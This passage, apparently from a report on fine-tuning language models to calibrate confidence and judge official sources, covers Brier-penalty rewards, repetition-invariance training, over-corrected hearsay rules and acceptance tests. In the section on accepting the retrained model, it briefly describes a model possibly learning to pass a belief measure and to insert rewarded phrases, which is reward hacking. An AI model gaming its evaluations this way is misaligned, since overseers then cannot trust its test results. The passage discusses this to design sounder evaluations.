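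Reinforcement learning is more useful when the model has to compose its own answer, for example to the question "What caused the collapse?" The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, and admitting ignorance earns as little as a mistake. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added the Brier penalty:

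reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

In this formula, *c* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not, and *q* is the model's stated confidence in it. An honest model whose answer has a probability *p* of being correct scores *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), or *p*², on average. It therefore always does best to choose the likeliest answer, rather than avoid the penalty by stating zero confidence in an answer it knows is wrong. If the contractor has a 46% chance of being at fault, "not at fault" with 54% confidence scores 0.29 on average, and "at fault" with 46% confidence scores 0.21. Claiming 95% confidence that the contractor is at fault scores −0.03.

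Not every proper scoring rule has this property. If the trainer used a logarithmic penalty instead, "not at fault" with 54% confidence would score about −0.15 on average. An absurd answer with zero confidence would score 0, so the model would learn to give absurd answers with zero confidence.

Damani and colleagues tested their reward on questions that require facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. They kept both paragraphs in a third of the examples, removed one in another third, and removed both in the rest, and they added irrelevant paragraphs to every example. This is close to what a contrast set needs, since the model should become less confident as evidence is removed. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 examples, once with the usual reward and once with their own.

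| | Usual reward | Reward with Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, same kind of question | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error, same kind of question | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Correct answers, six other sets of questions | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error, six other sets of questions | 0.46 | 0.21 |

Calibration error is the average gap between the model's stated confidence and how often it was right. The new reward almost eliminated the gap on familiar questions at little cost in accuracy. On the other sets it roughly halved the error, but a gap of 21 points is still large. (The untrained model had a gap of 40 points there, so the usual reward had made it slightly worse.)

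A well-calibrated model can still be poor at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. On the familiar questions, the model gave a correct answer higher confidence than an incorrect one in about 69% of comparisons, compared with 50% by chance. The experiment also treated every paragraph as true. It trained a model to detect missing evidence, but not to check whether an official source had any basis for its statement.

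### Training a model to ignore repetition

Schuster and colleagues provide the nearest example of fine-tuning a model to ignore an irrelevant feature of a source. They found that showing a table twice could overturn a model's preference for a more credible source. To correct this, they made pairs of prompts that were identical except that one repeated a table, and retrained a small model, Gemma-3-4B, to give the same answer to both. The target was the answer a frozen copy of the original model gave to the prompt without repetition. Matching that answer when the table was repeated counted for 80% of the training objective, and matching it when nothing was repeated counted for 20%. They then trained the model for a shorter period on only the prompts without repetition, to preserve its original preferences.

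The training examples named newspapers and individuals as sources, while the test used government agencies, social media users and different entities. Without retraining, repetition shifted the model's choice between a government table and one with no source by 45.9 percentage points. Retraining reduced that shift by 79.2%, to 9.55 points, and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government table. When the model was choosing between the government and a social media user, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 points to 7.2.

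These figures are averages over seven training runs, and they depend on a prompt that told the retrained model to consider the sources' credibility. Schuster and colleagues tested only one small model, on multiple-choice questions about tables, and say they do not know whether the method would work in more realistic settings. Still, the correction carried over to kinds of source not used in training, and a correction for official documents would need to do the same.

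A trainer could use similar pairs for certificates. When a certificate should make almost no difference, the model would learn to give nearly the same probability with and without it. The target probability should come from the evidence in each file, not from the original model's answers. In the invented test result given earlier, a model accepted 62 of 200 unsupported claims of fault even without a certificate, and a new model trained to match those answers would keep all 62 mistakes.

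### How a correction can go too far

Training out this error could introduce another, as happened when Zha and colleagues revised their hearsay rules, although they changed written instructions and not a model's weights. On 19 ordinary hearsay questions, their first revision raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 74% to 95%, and of Kimi K2.5 from 58% to 95%. But on the 14 questions about statements offered for another purpose, Opus's accuracy fell from 92.9% to 50%, as described earlier.

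The second revision explained the distinction the models had lost, telling them to ask whether a statement mattered as an act, such as an insult that damages a reputation, or as a report of something that had happened. This fixed the problem, but Opus's accuracy on ordinary hearsay fell from 95% to 84%. Because the groups were small, a single answer changed accuracy by five to seven percentage points, so only large changes mean much.

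The same thing could easily happen with official documents. A model that has learned to doubt an authority's account of an accident might also start to doubt that a valid letter appoints someone. Target answers that explain the difference between these cases should help, as the second revision did, but a trainer can confirm this only by testing the model on both kinds of question.

An automated version of Zha and colleagues' method undoes any revision that lowers accuracy by more than 2%. This rule would have blocked the first revision for Opus, but not for Haiku or Kimi, if it were applied to the overall hearsay scores. It would have blocked that revision for all three if it were applied separately to each question type.

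A model can also defer too readily to written rules. On 139 disputes about damaged parcels, Opus was right 82.7% of the time without rules and 74.1% with an early, uncorrected set. Zha and colleagues think it followed the rules even when its own reasoning was better. If a trainer has a model write target answers from a rulebook, people should check a sample of the answers against the evidence.

### When to accept the retrained model

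The trainer should decide what counts as success before training begins and keep the final test out of training. Sutradhar and Roger rewarded their model for never mentioning the tag. They warn that this made their measure of belief harder to trust, because the model may have learned to pass it. A model rewarded for writing "the report does not explain how the authority knew" might likewise add that sentence everywhere. The final test should therefore use new cases and fixed answers, and give no credit for particular phrases.

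A developer could reasonably require four things:

- The model accepts fewer unsupported claims on types of document that were absent from training. If it trained on accident reports and permits, the test could use laboratory certificates and minutes.
- The improvement carries over to other subjects, such as medicine or tax, and to questions about cause, fault and operation separately.
- Certificates still raise the model's probabilities when forgeries are common and the issuer is accurate.
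- The model accepts as many matched controls as it did before, for each type of document and claim.

The model should also remain as good at ordinary work as it was before the training. In one variant of their experiment with mathematics, Damani and colleagues first trained the model on 500 worked examples of reasoning about uncertainty. This gave the best calibration, but accuracy on other subjects fell significantly, possibly because the model had lost some of what it had learned earlier. A trainer who starts with written target answers to correct this error runs a similar risk.

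It takes more examples to show that performance on the controls has not dropped than to show a large improvement. If a model accepts 190 of 200 controls, or 95%, the margin of error is about three percentage points either way, so the test could easily miss a real loss of two points. The hearsay group's fourteen controls would be enough to catch a collapse like the one in Opus but not a modest decline.
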